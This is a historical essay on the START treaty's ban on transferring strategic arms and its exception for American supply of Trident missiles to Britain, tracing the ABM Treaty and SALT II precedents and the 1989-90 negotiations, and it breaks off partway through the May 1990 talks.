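# The ban on transferring strategic arms in START and its exception for allied cooperation

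## Why a treaty between two countries needs a rule about a third

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Both countries promised not to transfer the missiles and bombers it limited to anyone else, with an exception for existing supply relationships. In practice the exception covered one relationship, the American supply of submarine-launched missiles to Britain, and the two delegations needed years to agree on how much of that relationship it should protect. Any agreement that capped the AI chips two governments may hold would face the same problem, because chips can also be transferred to allies.

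### Three ways round a ceiling

A ceiling in a two-party treaty applies only to weapons the two parties have. In the U.S. State Department's official text, *START Treaty*, each party undertakes to reduce and limit "its strategic offensive arms", meaning its long-range missiles, their launchers and its heavy bombers. Suppose one party has a hundred missiles too many. It can scrap them or, if nothing in the treaty prevents it, give them to a friendly government that never signed. Either way, its own count falls by a hundred. But if it gives them away, its rival still faces as many missiles as before and can no longer inspect a hundred of them. A non-transfer clause prevents this by forbidding each party to give weapons the treaty limits to anyone outside it.

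A party can also keep ownership of its weapons but station them on an ally's territory. The weapons still count toward the treaty's limits, but the ally is not bound by the treaty, so the rival's inspectors have no right to enter its bases. Weapons stationed near the rival's border can also reach their targets sooner. A basing ban addresses these problems by prohibiting each party from stationing weapons limited by the treaty outside its national territory.

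The remaining route needs no hardware. A government can sign a pact promising an ally weapons or deployments that the arms treaty restricts, then cite that promise as an excuse when its rival complains. A conflicting-obligations clause rules out this excuse by having each party promise not to take on international commitments that contradict the treaty.

START had all three rules. Paragraph 28 of Article V banned foreign basing, Article XVI dealt with conflicting obligations, and the First Agreed Statement banned transfers. That statement was one of thirty-eight in an annex that was as binding as the treaty itself. The American government's commentary on the annex, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, acknowledges that the basing ban had a weak point because START gave neither side a right to inspect sites outside the other's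 territory.

Negotiators have sometimes wanted one sentence to cover all of this. A non-circumvention clause forbids a party to defeat a treaty's limits through other states or by any other means. Soviet negotiators proposed both a non-circumvention article and a non-transfer article during the talks on SALT II, the strategic arms agreement that preceded START. Both proposals appear in a joint draft of November 1975, attached to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. The non-circumvention article would have barred any action that could weaken or get round the agreement, through third states or in any other manner. The non-transfer article would have barred the parties from passing strategic offensive arms to other states or helping other states to develop them, in particular by supplying components, technical descriptions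 or blueprints.

A dispute under the non-transfer article would be about whether a missile or a drawing of one had gone abroad. Under the non-circumvention article, the parties could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the effects. A country might consider training an ally's crews or lending it a test range ordinary alliance business, while its rival considered it evasion. The Soviet side intended its general non-circumvention article to apply broadly. Along with it, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a request that did not involve transfers, asking for an American statement promising to reduce nuclear systems that could reach Soviet territory because of where the United States had deployed them.

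The general clause covers cases the drafters failed to foresee, but it leads to endless argument about what it covers. The specific clause is predictable, though a party can stay just outside it, for instance by sending parts instead of missiles. The 1975 wording on components and blueprints was meant to prevent this. START's transfer ban, by contrast, names only the arms that the treaty limits. The article on conflicting obligations was already in the 1975 draft, without the brackets that marked disputed language. It required little of either side, since a promise not to assume new obligations can leave an old one in place.

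### What START counted

The treaty set equal ceilings for the two countries. Starting seven years after it entered into force, each could have at most 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 accountable warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Delivery vehicles included intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. Accountable warheads were those the treaty attributed to weapons by rule. For example, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, even though it might carry twenty of the missiles.

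The treaty required the United States to cut its accountable warheads by 43 percent and the Soviet Union by 41 percent. According to the White House fact sheet issued on the day of signature, now in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), the United States had 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 accountable warheads in September 1990, and the Soviet Union had 2,500 and 10,271. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) dates the treaty's entry into force to 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and its expiry to 2009.

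Trident II, the missile that Britain had agreed to buy, is on START's list of American missile types. A Trident II deployed aboard an American submarine counted toward the treaty's ceilings, but the same missile aboard a British submarine did not. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) summarises an American government paper of 1980 that put the planned British force at about seven percent of total Soviet strategic forces, the same share as Britain's earlier missiles had represented in 1970. That share is modest, but a British force of fixed size would grow relative to Soviet forces as the treaty reduced them. If British warheads equalled seven percent of the Soviet total before START's cuts, the same number would equal about twelve percent afterward.

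### What Britain bought and what it built

Britain's nuclear supply rests on two agreements, one for knowledge and materials and the other for missiles. In 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the exchange of atomic information with every other country, including Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. Doyle (2015) recounts in *A Foregone Conclusion* that opinion in Congress shifted after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and Britain tested its own thermonuclear weapons. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 then let the two governments exchange nuclear information and materials, and an amendment in 1959 added nuclear technology.

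The United States supplies the missiles under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, named after the first American SLBM that Britain acquired. According to *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (1987), a minute from the British defence staff, the United States must provide missiles "less warheads", together with equipment and supporting services, "of such types and in such quantities" as Britain may from time to time require. The agreement has treaty status and creates continuing obligations in international law. When they concluded it, the two governments also exchanged notes linking it to the 1958 agreement.

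That open wording allowed the agreement to cover later missiles. On 15 July 1980 Britain announced that it would buy Trident I, and in September the two governments agreed that the 1963 agreement should apply to it. In 1982 they amended the arrangement again so that Britain could buy the more powerful Trident II (D-5) instead. The United States took payment partly in kind. For Trident I it charged $100 million towards research and development instead of the $400 million American law would have required. Burr's documents link the lower price to British air defence for American bases and wider American use of Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean. For Trident II it charged $116 million after first proposing $222 million, and Britain made general promises about its conventional forces.

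Although the contracts are written as sales, Doyle explains that Britain leases its Trident missiles and does not own any particular one. The United States makes and services them and supplies the software that aims and fires them. Britain builds the submarines and the warheads, but the warheads have depended on American information and materials provided under the 1958 agreement. In March 1980 a US National Security Council staff official warned that the United States could not yet firmly promise the plutonium Britain would need for its new warheads.

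This division of labour made Britain unusually exposed to a transfer ban. The missile is the part of its force that comes from the United States, and a ban on transferring strategic offensive arms would cover it. Britain had also stopped trying to make its own. In 1960 the government had cancelled Blue Streak, the last missile the country was developing for itself, because of its cost and its vulnerability to attack. A transfer ban without an exception would also have put Washington under two incompatible duties, one to Moscow not to supply missiles and an older one to London to supply them on request.

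### British doubts about the supplier

Britain's nuclear force used American missiles, but Britain wanted it under its own control largely because it could not be certain of American support. A central point in a British Cabinet discussion in March 1982, which Burr quotes, was that "no one could foresee" how NATO or American views on defending Europe would change over thirty or forty years. A defence ministry paper of July 1980 had argued that a Trident force could still deter Moscow if the United States held back from a war.

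Britain had already seen one such promise fail. It had given up Blue Streak expecting to get Skybolt, an air-launched missile being developed for the American air force. In November 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his British counterpart that the United States was cancelling Skybolt. The missile had cost $500 million and failed all five of its flight tests, so the decision made financial sense, and Doyle cites evidence that London had received regular reports of the trouble. The cancellation still set off the worst crisis between the two governments since Suez in 1956. British officials suspected that Washington might use it to push Britain into giving up nuclear weapons. A strong group in the State Department did want this, because they feared that the British example would encourage West Germany to want its own weapons. President Kennedy settled the crisis at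 Nassau in December 1962 by offering Britain Polaris.

Washington had cancelled Skybolt for budgetary reasons, but arms control gave London a different reason to worry, because the Soviet Union could press Washington to stop supplying Britain and offer concessions in return. Some evidence for this fear came in 1973, when Britain asked about Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, in its full version with MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target). James Schlesinger, who was about to become defence secretary, advised Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, against the sale. American negotiators in SALT had rejected both a ban on such missiles at sea and a ban on transfers, and Schlesinger thought a public debate about arming Britain with them would hurt the American position. Kissinger told the British ambassador that the sale would "create Congressional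 and Soviet problems". He also had reasons unrelated to SALT, including a reluctance to put Britain too far ahead of France. Britain did not get Poseidon and instead improved its Polaris missiles itself, at a cost that kept rising.

The pattern was milder in 1979. A few weeks after Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in May, the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, assured her defence minister that SALT would not limit any commitment to transfer technology. In October President Carter wrote to Thatcher that he would agree to a request for Trident I, but asked her not to make it yet. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II first, so that a Trident sale would not give Moscow an excuse to wreck it. He also wanted NATO to settle its plans for new missiles in Europe. The gist of Carter and Thatcher's meeting in December was that American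 agreement depended on ratification. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan days later made ratification unlikely, but the White House still stalled for months. SALT did not ultimately prevent the transfer, as Vance had promised, but Britain had to wait on a treaty to which it was not a party.

The two supply agreements did not remove the risk either. The defence staff minute of *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* judged the missile agreement to be as tight as Britain could reasonably expect, but either side could end the 1958 agreement on one year's notice, and the flow of information under it depended on how competent the Americans thought Britain was. When Britain suspended nuclear testing in the 1960s, the United States withdrew everything but basic technical help. The minute concluded that there could be no guarantee against termination if an American administration came to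 think its interests were suffering.

Historians disagree about how precarious Britain's supply of American missiles was. Some treat the Trident sales as the natural continuation of a pattern set in 1958. Doyle argues that Carter and Reagan agreed to sell only when it suited Washington, and would have set British wishes aside if they had clashed with larger aims. The refusal of 1973 and the delay of 1979 fit Doyle's account better, though after Skybolt no administration took back a missile it had promised. The difference may have mattered little to a British official reading a draft arms treaty, because on either view the safe course was a treaty that explicitly allowed supply to continue.

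### A broad exception or a narrow one

Kissinger had told Nixon in 1973 that the United States gained from keeping Britain "in the nuclear business", and later administrations got bases, conventional forces and a stronger NATO out of the arrangement. The United States therefore shared Britain's interest in an exception that covered their continuing nuclear cooperation rather than a particular weapon. An exception that named Trident I, which Britain chose in July 1980, would have been obsolete in under two years, because the United States then decided to take that missile out of service and Britain was buying Trident II by March 1982.

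To Moscow, the same sequence looked like a reason to keep the exception narrow. By Burr's figures, Trident I had a range of 4,000 nautical miles and carried 100-kiloton warheads, while Trident II had a range of about 7,500 nautical miles and could carry 475-kiloton warheads. If the exception protected the relationship itself, later upgrades would also be lawful, while Soviet forces stayed under a fixed ceiling. Even if the exception were worded reciprocally, only the United States stood to gain, because the Soviet Union said it had no comparable supply arrangement with any country.

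In the START talks, Soviet negotiators tried to limit the exception to Trident II and, when that failed, to SLBMs. The United States rejected both limits "categorically", according to the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*. It said that it was protecting the maintenance of an independent British deterrent, and that Trident II was only what that deterrent required at the time.

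## The first transfer rules, 1972 to 1982: the ABM Treaty and SALT II

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a non-transfer clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, nineteen years before START. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow that May to limit missiles designed to shoot down other missiles. The clause had no exception for allies. The two governments could not agree on a similar rule for offensive weapons. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, included only a general promise not to circumvent the treaty, and the two sides disagreed about what it meant.

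### A flat ban on exporting missile defences

Article IX of the ABM Treaty barred each party from transferring "ABM systems or their components limited by this Treaty" to other states and from deploying them outside its national territory. Article X barred each party from taking on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty.

Because Article IX named components, a party could not ship a system abroad in pieces. Agreed Statement G, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, extends the obligation to technical descriptions and blueprints "specially worked out" for building the systems and their components. It does not restrict general knowledge of radar or rocketry. In 1975, Soviet negotiators proposed a non-transfer article for SALT II that closely resembled this wording and would have applied to offensive missiles the restriction Washington had already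 accepted for defensive ones.

The United States gave up little by accepting the ban on transfers in 1972. The treaty was meant to keep both countries from defending their whole territory. After a 1974 amendment, it limited each to a single deployment area with 100 launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. It also banned sea-based, air-based and space-based systems, according to the National Security Archive. Under these limits, neither country would have much to export. No ally relied on American interceptors as Britain relied on Polaris, so the ban broke no existing promise. Britain even gained from the treaty, since its small missile force would face at most a hundred Soviet interceptors rather than a nationwide defence.

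In April 1972 the American delegation stated for the record that the transfer rule in Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive arms, because transfers of those arms were a more complicated question.

The ban became a nuisance once allies took an interest in missile defence. Britain, Germany and Israel took part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the research programme Ronald Reagan launched in 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* criticised the ban for preventing the United States from passing ABM components and technology to these countries, and called for an agreement with Moscow to relax it for non-nuclear systems. But Article IX remained unchanged until the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002.

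### Why Moscow wanted to stop cruise missile transfers

The argument over transfers in SALT II was mostly about the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies a warhead to its target at low altitude. The United States began work on a new long-range type in 1972. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes a submarine version about twenty feet long that could fit in a torpedo tube. It had flown more than 2,000 miles in tests, and its developers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. An observer could not tell from the outside how far such a missile could fly or whether its warhead was nuclear. In 1977 the United States began developing a ground-launched version for use in Europe.

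European governments were interested in cruise missiles partly because of the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of over 3,000 miles. It could reach any of their capitals but not the United States, so the SALT II ceilings did not cover it. They also saw uses for cruise missiles in a conventional war. In the autumn of 1977 Manfred Wörner, who chaired the defence committee of the West German parliament, wrote that NATO had to exploit such technology to be able to repel a large Soviet attack.

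Huisken thinks Moscow most feared a West German cruise missile. He reconstructs the case the Soviet defence ministry might have made. As long as the ground-launched missile was a nuclear weapon, the Americans would keep custody of the warheads. But it would soon be accurate enough to be useful with ordinary explosives, and nothing prevented West Germany from building a conventional version under its own control, especially with American technical help. If the Germans later acquired nuclear weapons, perhaps in secret, they would already have an accurate way to deliver them. This is Huisken's guess at Soviet reasoning, but it explains why Soviet negotiators cared about the transfer of technology as well as about American missiles in Europe, which a basing ban could have dealt with.

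### From a specific ban to a general clause

A Ford administration paper, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, proposed deleting the articles on non-transfer and non-circumvention that Moscow wanted and postponing both issues. It also proposed setting no limits for the time being on most cruise missiles or on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the Americans considered able to reach the United States. The two sides did not agree on these terms, and the Carter administration inherited the problem.

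By May 1977 the negotiators had a new framework. The main treaty would run until the end of 1985, and a three-year protocol would cover the issues they could not settle for that long. In September Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, worked out many of the details. Neither country would deploy ground-launched or sea-launched cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres during the protocol. The Soviet side also insisted on precise treaty language prohibiting the transfer of strategic weapon technology to third parties, but the ministers left that point open.

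Together, the two provisions would have prevented the European allies from hosting or buying American ground-launched missiles of useful range, and from obtaining American help in building their own. The allies' worries became public around NATO's ministerial meetings in December 1977. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), both Vance and the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, had to reassure them.

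Brown and Vance gave the allies slightly different assurances. Huisken quotes Brown as saying that the United States had made "no commitment not to transfer cruise missile technology" to its allies while the protocol was in force. Vance emphasised that the limits would last only three years, after which the United States would be free to supply the missiles or the technology. An ally could have taken Vance's assurance to mean that the United States was not free to supply them before then.

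Soviet negotiators kept pressing for a strict ban on transfers, and in January 1978 they also proposed a ban on deploying cruise missiles close to Soviet borders. When Vance visited Moscow in April, the Soviet side tentatively offered a compromise in which it would drop the specific ban on transfers and accept a general non-circumvention clause. Huisken suggests that the Americans may have made a concession on deployment in return. Vance reportedly had instructions to insist only on the right to station conventionally armed cruise missiles in Europe, which implied that nuclear-armed ones were negotiable.

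Each side could see the result as a partial success. The Soviet Union had asked for two articles in 1975 and would get a version of one. The United States had wanted to postpone both, and it avoided the one that would have mentioned transfers by name.

The allies were reassured only briefly, because they suspected that Moscow would demand an extension of the protocol as a condition for further talks. Huisken confirms that Moscow openly expected one. The West German politician Kurt Birrenbach, whom the Heritage Foundation quotes, called the idea that the option would reopen after three years "a highly doubtful prospect". The new clause also worried the allies, because Moscow could use it to object to the transfers that the abandoned article would have banned.

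European leaders mostly kept these doubts private. In January 1979 the British, French and West German leaders met Carter on Guadeloupe and publicly supported the treaty. The Heritage Foundation, which sympathised with the treaty's American critics, attributed their silence to domestic politics, a wish not to weaken Carter and a sense that criticism would come too late to matter. NZPA-Reuter's *Some misgivings in Europe*, reported from Brussels that May, also described general support and private misgivings.

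### Articles XII and XIII

The signed text of SALT II is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In Article XII, each party undertakes "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", through other states "or in any other manner". Article XIII repeats the ABM Treaty's clause on conflicting obligations almost word for word.

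Article XII begins by stating its purpose, to ensure the "viability and effectiveness" of the treaty. Article IX of the ABM Treaty, which banned transfers, had begun with the same phrase, but Article XII followed it with a milder rule. This rule was also narrower than the Soviet draft of 1975. It forbade only circumventing the treaty's provisions, while the Soviet draft would have barred any action that could weaken the agreement. Such actions could include things the treaty allowed, such as helping an ally to build up its own forces.

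SALT II did not define circumvention, though it defined many other terms. Carter and Brezhnev signed many agreed statements and common understandings along with the treaty. One defines a "significant increase" in test launchers as fifteen percent or more. Another treats a land-based missile as a new type if its length, diameter or weight differs from existing ones by more than five percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* prints each of these texts beneath its article, and there are none beneath Articles XII and XIII. SALT II therefore had no counterpart to the ABM Treaty's statement on blueprints. The negotiators had argued about technology transfer for too long to have forgotten the issue, and they probably left out such a statement because they could not agree on one.

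This omission left the transfer of cruise missiles unsettled. The *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union*, published by the Office of the Historian, barred both parties from deploying cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres on land or at sea before the end of 1981. The protocol was an integral part of the treaty, so Article XII applied to it too. But the protocol restricted only the two parties' own deployments and did not mention supplying missiles to anyone else. If the United States had sold West Germany a longer-range missile in 1980, the Soviet Union could have argued from the wording that the Americans were doing through another state what they had promised not to do themselves. The wording would also have supported an American reply that West Germany had promised nothing and was free to deploy what it liked.

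The best evidence of the Soviet reading comes from Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who campaigned against SALT II. In January 1979 he wrote that the planned clause appeared to ban significant transfers of the weapons that the agreement limited. He thought its effect on components and technology was unclear, but passed on reports that Moscow understood it to cover components, blueprints and any technology directly related to those weapons. Nitze had an interest in making the clause look dangerous, and he was repeating what others had said. Still, the reading he described matches what Soviet negotiators had asked for in 1975 and again in 1977, so they may well have hoped to get it from the general clause.

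### What Washington told its allies

The United States gave its NATO allies its interpretation of the non-circumvention clause in a statement in June 1979, the month SALT II was signed. It said the clause would not affect existing cooperation with them or prevent cooperation in modernising their forces. The United States would decide case by case on allied requests for weapons of a kind that the treaty limited.

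The first part of this suited Britain well, because it already had American submarine-launched missiles and replacing Polaris with Trident could pass as modernisation. West Germany had no strategic missiles to modernise and could rely only on the promise to consider requests individually. That promise left the decision to the United States and did not commit it to supplying anything.

START would later exempt "patterns of cooperation" that existed when the parties signed it. The same principle is recognisable in the 1979 statement, which protected a relationship without listing the weapons that might be transferred under it. It is less certain that START's drafters also took the phrase from that statement. START's exemption legally bound both parties, while the 1979 text was a unilateral statement to third states, and Moscow had not agreed to it.

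The statement was nonetheless an achievement for the allies, who did not take part in the SALT negotiations. *Beyond Parity*, a history of Europe's part in the SALT process, argues that they began to shape American arms control policy during the Carter years. In this case they could not change the wording of Article XII, but they got a written explanation of how the United States would apply it.

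In the House of Lords on 25 October 1979, Lord Mottistone asked whether the British government was satisfied with the American assurances about circumvention under Article XII. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of parliamentary debates, Lord Trefgarne replied that it was "satisfied that British interests are safeguarded". He did not describe the assurances or give a British view of what the article meant. Mottistone's only further question was about monitoring Soviet weapons tests.

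The private assurances that Vance and Carter gave the British government in 1979 were better reasons for confidence than those Trefgarne gave. They mattered more to Britain than any reading of Article XII because they came from the people who would decide.

### Selling Trident under an unratified treaty

In July 1980 Britain announced that it would buy Trident I, which raised the question that Article XII had left open. The agreed statements to SALT II listed the missile, under the name Trident C-4, among the American SLBMs with multiple warheads, so the treaty clearly limited missiles of this type.

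By then, however, the treaty's status was in doubt. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, and the Senate never approved it. According to an account published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, international law still required each signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it made clear that it did not intend to become a party. Carter also announced in 1980 that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

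When the United States agreed in March 1982 to supply Trident II instead, Reagan was president and the protocol's expiry date had passed. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that two months later Reagan said he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He evidently did not think the Trident sale undercut them.

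On the American reading, the sales were compatible with the treaty. The United States made both Trident sales by amending the Polaris agreement of 1963, as Doyle notes. The sales therefore continued and modernised existing cooperation, which the United States had told NATO the clause would not prevent. Using an old agreement also helped with Article XIII, which covered only obligations that a party took on later. A Soviet lawyer could have replied that a promise to supply a new missile is a new obligation, whatever document contains it.

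The way SALT II counted weapons gave Washington a better argument. Its main ceiling, due to fall from 2,400 to 2,250 in 1981, applied to bombers and missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Britain was going to put its Trident missiles in submarines that it built itself, so selling it the missiles would not lower the American launcher total or make room for more launchers. The sale was therefore not the simple kind of evasion in which a country gives away surplus weapons to get under a limit.

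Moscow could have called the sale a circumvention only by treating the British force as part of the American one. It had come close to doing so earlier in SALT, when it demanded compensation for the British and French nuclear forces. Huisken recounts that Moscow dropped this demand at the Vladivostok summit in November 1974, where Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings. Gromyko warned in 1977 that deep cuts would reopen the issue, but SALT II's ceilings made no allowance for allied forces.

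None of this guaranteed that Moscow would accept the sales quietly, which had been Brzezinski's worry in 1979.

### What a general clause forbids when the parties disagree

Some acts would have broken Article XII under any reading, because they would have used an ally as cover for a party's own forces. If the United States had reached its ceiling and then put its surplus submarines under the British flag while keeping command of them, it could not have defended this as cooperation with an ally. Nor could it have had a factory in West Germany make and deploy for it a weapon that the treaty prohibited.

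Sales to an ally for its own use were different, and the treaty provided no way to settle a dispute about them. Article XVII allowed the two governments to take compliance questions and ambiguous situations to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they had set up in 1972. But the commission could only consider such questions, and because it represented just the two parties, neither could be outvoted. A party could also leave the treaty under Article XIX on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but this would have been a drastic response to a shipment of blueprints.

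The history of the talks favours the American reading. Soviet negotiators had asked for a specific ban on transfers and then withdrawn it, so they could not easily claim that the general clause contained the same ban. They could reply that they had accepted the clause in exchange, and had received very little if it allowed every transfer that the abandoned article would have stopped. This argument has some force against the broadest American position, but it does not show which transfers the clause prohibited, and the text the Soviet Union signed did not mention any.

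In practice the uncertainty helped the supplier. Under a ban like Article IX of the ABM Treaty, the United States would have needed Soviet consent to sell Trident to Britain. Under Article XII of SALT II, it could go ahead and leave Moscow to decide how strongly to object. The allies were less secure, because they depended on an American interpretation that a later administration could revise or bargain away. West Germany never tested that interpretation, because in December 1979 NATO chose to deploy cruise missiles that the United States would own and operate, which involved no transfer. Britain tested it twice and got its missiles both times, from administrations that wanted to sell them.

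## The dispute over British Trident in the START talks, 1982 to 1990

The START talks opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982, three months after the United States had agreed to supply Britain with Trident II. The two delegations were there to negotiate about their own countries' weapons, but Andrei Gromyko had warned in 1977 that deep cuts would bring back the question of allied forces, and START was intended to make such cuts. The question did return, with Soviet negotiators wanting to know which American weapons Britain could receive while the treaty was in force. For most of 1990 they did not get a satisfactory answer.

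### British forces outside the talks

For years larger disputes held up the talks. Nazarkin (2021), the last chief Soviet negotiator for START, recalls that Moscow would cut offensive arms only if both sides pledged not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for a set period. It first proposed fifteen to twenty years, then came down to ten at the Reykjavik summit in 1986. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on START, Moscow stopped insisting on this condition in September 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, visited the American secretary of state, James Baker, in Wyoming. By then Reagan had left office without a START treaty. President Bush had chosen a new chief negotiator, Richard Burt, and the talks had resumed that June after a review of American policy.

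The British government maintained that START did not apply to its forces. In June 1988 Lord Kennet asked in the House of Lords whether START's planned verification measures would cover or affect the Trident missiles that Britain hoped to buy. His question, in Hansard (1988), listed measures from that summer's Moscow summit, including declarations of production and repair sites, inspections to check the declarations, and continuous monitoring at the gates of critical factories. The same American plants would make and service missiles for both navies, so Soviet inspectors counting American missiles might find British ones among them.

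In December an MP asked how inspectors would verify the part of the two navies' pooled Trident stock that was in British custody. According to Hansard (1988), William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the talks covered "United States and Soviet strategic weapons only". He added that the two sides had not yet agreed the details of verification, and that Britain was in regular contact with both about START.

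Waldegrave's answer was right about the treaty's limits, but START could also affect Britain through American deliveries of Trident missiles. The United States could promise Moscow not to deliver them to Britain, even if British weapons remained outside the talks.

### The American statement of December 1989

On 9 December 1989 the American delegation handed over a formal statement to rule out any such promise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, the United States stressed Britain's legal and sovereign right to an independent nuclear deterrent and its own commitment to a broad pattern of close cooperation in maintaining and modernising that force. This included selling Britain Trident II missiles and supporting them afterwards, with access to American test ranges. Missiles for Britain that were not aboard submarines would stay in storage at King's Bay, Georgia,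 where Americans would also prepare them for issue.

Moscow learned a good deal from the statement about how the Trident arrangement worked. But the statement described the Trident sale as only one part of the cooperation, without specifying what else it might include. The word "modernising" suggested weapons after Trident II, and nothing limited these to submarines. The Soviet side spent the next ten months trying to get the Americans to define the limits of the cooperation.

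Negotiators discussed two specific rules, the ban on transfers and the promise not to take on conflicting obligations, under the heading of non-circumvention. Neither side was now proposing to rely on a general clause like Article XII of SALT II.

### British tests and American warhead counts

The Soviets also had a narrower worry about flight tests. START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and neither party could test or deploy a missile with more re-entry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) than that number. The testing limit mattered because a navy is unlikely to rely on a missile load that nobody has flight-tested.

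Britain would have the same missile but would not be bound by the warhead limit. If the treaty attributed eight warheads to Trident II and a British submarine fired one with twelve, the American engineers who made and serviced the missile could learn that it worked with twelve without the United States breaking any rule. The American commentary gives only the American side of this exchange, but its assurances make sense as answers to this kind of worry.

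American negotiators said that Britain, as a sovereign country, could test and deploy Trident II with whatever warheads it thought appropriate, and that this would not change the number of warheads attributed to American Trident IIs. They also said that British tests would not circumvent the treaty and that Britain could use American ranges for them. None of this would have reassured a Soviet officer, because the United States could learn things from British tests that the American count would not reflect.

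Burt's delegation made a more useful offer on 11 July 1990. The United States would treat any ICBM or SLBM launched from a test range or elsewhere on American soil as an American missile. Every such launch would follow the treaty's rules, including the limits on re-entry vehicles. Launches of British missiles from British submarines would remain a matter for Britain alone, and the treaty would not regulate the radar and radio equipment that the United States used to help track them. The chief Soviet negotiator said his side was satisfied.

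The assurance prevented a disguised American test, in which the United States would launch an overloaded missile from its own territory and call it British. A British submarine could still fire a Trident with extra warheads at sea while the Eastern Test Range at Cape Canaveral in Florida supported the flight. In these exchanges the negotiators used "test range" loosely to include Cape Canaveral, but START defines a test range as a land area for launching ICBMs or SLBMs, and the Eastern Test Range does not qualify.

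Moscow could probably accept this without much risk. If the United States had learned from a British test that Trident II could carry more warheads, it could have used that knowledge only by leaving or breaking the treaty, which separately prohibited deploying the missile with more than its attributed number.

### Nearly agreed in the spring of 1990

Three months earlier, the two sides had seemed close to settling the wider question of what Britain could receive. Shevardnadze came to Washington on 4–6 April 1990 to prepare for a summit in late May. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the closing session, Burt reported that he and Nazarkin had substantially narrowed their differences on non-circumvention. He believed they had found a solution, provided the lawyers approved the wording. Nazarkin had nothing to add. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that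 Baker publicly listed non-circumvention among the START issues on which the two sides had made progress.

On 16 May the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's leading body, approved instructions for Baker's mid-May visit to Moscow, which the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990) gives in translation. Shevardnadze could accept a conflicting-obligations clause as Article XIII of the draft treaty. The article would not apply to "obligations of cooperation" that the parties already had with other countries when they signed. Shevardnadze was also to confirm a Soviet unilateral statement that the ban on circumvention included a ban on transfers, again with an exception for existing obligations.

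The Soviet leadership had therefore accepted the principle of an exception before Baker arrived. In return, it wanted each side to tell the other about all its existing obligations to allies concerning strategic arms, or to state that it had none. The Americans would have to do this for every ally, "not only in relation to England". The Soviet leadership also wanted them to explain whether cooperation with Britain was limited to the sale of Trident. The translation has "Trident-III", presumably a slip for Trident II.

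The Soviet word "obligations" suggested a narrower exception than Washington wanted, because obligations are written into agreements. The United States and Britain had already extended the Polaris agreement to cover Trident, and they could have extended it again to cover a later submarine missile. It would have been much harder to find an existing American obligation to supply Britain with cruise missiles for its bombers. American officials preferred the term "pattern of cooperation", which could include weapons not yet promised. By September the agreed text used the American term.

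The same instructions contained another restriction on transfers. The United States wanted to exempt Tacit Rainbow, a non-nuclear air-launched cruise missile, from the range limit under negotiation. Moscow was willing to allow this on several conditions, including that the United States not transfer the missile to other countries. Soviet negotiators had tried in the 1970s to stop the United States from passing cruise missiles to West Germany, and the condition suggests that this concern persisted.

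### Trident II and "everything else"

Baker's talks in Moscow began fairly well. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State* (1990) describes a meeting of the two START negotiators on 17 May, at which Burt said that it was the American side's turn to respond on non-circumvention.

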